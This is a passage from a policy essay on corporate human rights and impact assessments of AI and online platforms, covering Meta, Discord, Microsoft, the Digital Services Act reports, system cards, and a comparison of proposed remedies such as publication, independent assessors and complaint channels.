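Even here, readers can trace changes to BSR more easily than to the people affected. Meta's final update discusses five recommendations but credits outsiders' feedback with shaping only one of the changes, faster handling of urgent reports from the civil society groups it calls "Trusted Partners". Meta also says that its steps "may correlate to" BSR's points, without accepting that BSR was right.

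### Talking to the team that builds the product

Discord's work with ECNL took place closer to the product. In 2024, working with the Discord team that builds machine learning models for safety, they tested ECNL's framework for meaningful engagement. According to ECNL, these models flag harmful content and help with moderation, and the project focused on teenagers' safety. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* describes the aim as finding out how AI could better address bullying and harassment.

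The pilot was one reason ECNL revised its framework in October 2025, so the consultation had a traceable effect on guidance that other companies can use. A change in what Discord's models flag would be stronger evidence that consulting people affects products. Both partners had reasons to present the project well. But a Discord safety specialist whom ECNL quotes in *From theory to practice* called it "exactly the kind of meaningful engagement I value most", which suggests it won support among the staff who could use the findings.

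### Reports that the law makes public

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to publish their risk assessments, whereas Meta could choose whether to publish in India. The reports are often more than 100 pages long, according to *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

ECNL (2026) reviewed the reports and, despite their length, could not tell how stakeholder engagement had informed the results. It also found too little evidence for many of the platforms' claims, and asked whether the assessments were mere "check box" exercises. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy compared the reports published in November 2025 with the previous year's, focusing on risks to elections and public debate. Arning writes that they found no relevant progress.

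These reviewers campaign for tougher enforcement, and civil society groups have an interest in being consulted more. Even so, a platform could easily answer the criticism about consultation by naming one change it made because of what someone told it. OpenAI can do this when it assesses ChatGPT under the same law.

### What model developers publish at release

Developers of general-purpose models usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a major model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o (2024) describes work with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries. It also reports that OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a filter to catch others, partly because of the risk of fraud. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) also covers tests by outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

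Outside testing can lead to traceable decisions, but it is different from consulting affected people. A tester can show that a model will copy a stranger's voice without meeting anyone who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam. A test also can't determine how much weight those losses should have against the benefits of voice copying.

Test results could also block a release, which consultation could not do. Under the safety framework OpenAI used in 2024, it could not release a model that still rated "high" for dangers such as cyberattacks or weapons after safeguards. Objections from rejected job applicants would not have triggered that rule, no matter how many OpenAI interviewed.

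Microsoft has gone a little further towards consultation. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a testing alliance with 18 universities and says the company is "listening to teens" about healthy interaction with AI. According to its 2025 human rights report, Microsoft also commissioned a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of generative AI in 2024 and has published an executive summary.

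### Zero out of 200

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, looked for assessments like these at 200 of the most influential technology companies. According to its *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), none gave evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering the AI systems they develop, buy or use.

The test was strict. The criteria published by Wikirate require a company to describe the assessment's scope, the people affected and the risks to them, and to show that it consults stakeholders and monitors impacts throughout the life of its AI. Microsoft's assessment of its work with US police would satisfy much of this, but it covered only one set of customers. The zero therefore means that no company has publicly documented a complete process. Some companies do partial assessments, and others may do thorough ones in private.

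Partial disclosure is also uncommon. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) found that what companies published mostly concerned narrow uses of AI and tended to omit key information about scope and results. The Alliance also reports in its benchmark that few companies explain how they engage outside stakeholders on AI. In a UNESCO report covering companies more generally, 72% of those examined reported no AI impact assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Among the rest, 7% reported an HRIA.

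### Defining the harm

An assessment can do well on most of the five questions and still describe the wrong problem. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues made this argument in a 2021 paper on algorithmic impact assessments. They distinguish harms, which people suffer, from "impacts", which assessors construct so that an organisation can measure and manage them. What counts as an impact depends on who does the assessing and whom they answer to. If affected people have no part in deciding this, the impacts an assessment reports may have little to do with the harms they suffer.

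In hiring, for example, a developer might define the impact as the difference between men's and women's average scores on a set of test CVs, which engineers can measure and reduce. An applicant with a gap in her employment may experience the harm as thirty rejections with no explanation and nobody to ask. The developer could eliminate the measured difference without helping her.

Assessors also tend to place the cause of a harm outside the company. Smith and colleagues compared supplying a general cloud platform to supplying paper for a book, and concluded that the supplier cannot be responsible for every later abuse. That is a reasonable point, but it directs attention to the police and away from what Microsoft might build differently. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) found that in their Digital Services Act reports, platforms mostly blame outside actors, rather than their own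 structure, for risks to elections and public debate. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* criticises the first round of reports for neglecting platform design. BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar also neglected the design of News Feed.

Every assessor has to simplify, because a company cannot act on "people feel powerless" until someone turns it into a task, such as giving each applicant a reason for the decision. ECNL and the research institute Data & Society jointly recommended in 2021 that affected people take part in the assessment itself. Applicants could then say whether a reason would help them or they would rather have a person review the decision. Meta's refusal to track attacks on particular groups shows why the choice of measure matters. Without those figures, neither the company nor its critics can easily tell whether attacks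 on Muslims or Jews are becoming more common.

### Cosmetic compliance, and what a weak assessment is still good for

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec used the term "cosmetic compliance" in 2003 for internal procedures that protect a company from blame but do little to change its conduct. Critics see impact assessments the same way. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now said that, unless Meta released the India findings, people would rightly see its report as "appearing to do something, without doing anything meaningful at all".

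The best argument that finished assessments matter is that even a weak one leaves a record. Smith and colleagues recorded the objections to excluding military customers from the assessment and suggested that Microsoft assess that business. Investors who want a new review of the company's due diligence have since cited the 2023 recommendations. After BSR's warnings about Myanmar, Facebook could no longer claim ignorance. 7amleh could hold Meta to a numbered list. Open Terms Archive now keeps and tracks the Digital Services Act reports, which makes it harder for a platform to revise one unnoticed.

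An assessment can also help employees who already want a change. A safety engineer who suspects that a product harms people has a better chance of getting a budget if an outside expert has said so in writing. Microsoft says that a 2018 HRIA of AI was "foundational" to the responsible AI programme it set up the following year. This is the company's own account, and Microsoft might have set up such a programme anyway, but the claim fits the way large organisations work.

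This defence is persuasive only if someone can use the record. Some people inside Meta may have supported the India assessment, but the people interviewed for it cannot quote it. A published assessment full of general statements is not much more useful to them. Weak assessments are therefore worth having when they contain specific warnings, but they do harm when a company uses them to avoid further questions.

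### Comparing the cures

Reformers have proposed publishing the assessments, using independent assessors, funding participants, creating a power to halt releases, and giving people ways to complain afterwards. These measures would have helped in different ways in the two clearest failures.

| Cure | Meta in India | Microsoft and the recorded phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes, interviewees could have checked the findings | Little, since Microsoft did publish but left out the military |
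| Independent assessors | Only if they could decide to publish | Only if they could set the scope |
| Funding for participants | Some, if it reached people outside established groups | Little, since groups had already given a warning |
| Power to halt | Perhaps, for new features | Yes, if it covered contracts with customers |
| Complaints after release | For people who saw the harmful posts | Little, since those recorded did not know where the calls were stored |

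Publishing the assessments is the least demanding remedy, and most of the others depend on it. Companies worry about security, and people may speak less freely if they expect to see their words in print. *Meta*, a statement by the free expression group ARTICLE 19, proposes removing only the sensitive details and writing future assessments so that companies can publish them in full. Microsoft's assessors protected individuals while still naming organisations that agreed to it. The Digital Services Act reports show that publication alone is not enough. The rules should also require a company to list each recommendation, what it decided and why, and which groups had raised the issue. Meta's updates on Israel and Palestine already come close to this, but they leave out which groups raised each issue.

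Independence needs to cover the choice of assessor and the scope of the assessment, as well as the writing. Foley Hoag controlled its research, interviews and conclusions for Microsoft, but Microsoft excluded military customers from the assessment, and the assessors did not review any individual contracts. A regulator, or a panel chosen jointly by the company and outside groups, could appoint the assessor and approve the scope while the company paid. The company would still have to cooperate, because even an independent assessor will learn little if she cannot see the contracts or test the model.

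The DSA Observatory's *Who speaks and who is heard* describes civil society groups that cannot afford to travel to consultations or do their own research. Some join coalitions to gain access and influence. An independent fund for small groups and affected individuals would help more of them take part, but it would not make anyone act on what they said. The DSA Observatory therefore also wants regulators to evaluate how platforms engage with civil society as part of checking whether platforms comply with the law.

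A power to halt a release is the strongest remedy and the most disputed, because no single group has a good claim to veto a model that everyone uses. A more modest rule would delay release until a named executive had answered the most severe findings in writing. This would give consultation a little of the influence over releases that safety tests already have. The case for acting before release is especially strong for models that people can download, but even a cloud company has limited power after release. When Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services, the unit apparently planned to move the data to a competitor.

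Complaint channels are the only one of these remedies designed for harms that nobody predicted. Microsoft runs a phone and online service that takes anonymous reports from employees and outsiders, but the section it added in 2025 for concerns about its technology is for employees. Smith and colleagues had recommended a dedicated channel for civil society groups that would handle the most severe concerns first. Letting groups complain on other people's behalf would matter in cases like the recorded phone calls, where the victims could not have known that Azure was involved.

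Rejected job applicants are in a similar position. A developer could require employers that use its model for hiring to tell applicants which model assessed them, give a reason for each rejection, and forward any complaint about the model itself to the developer.
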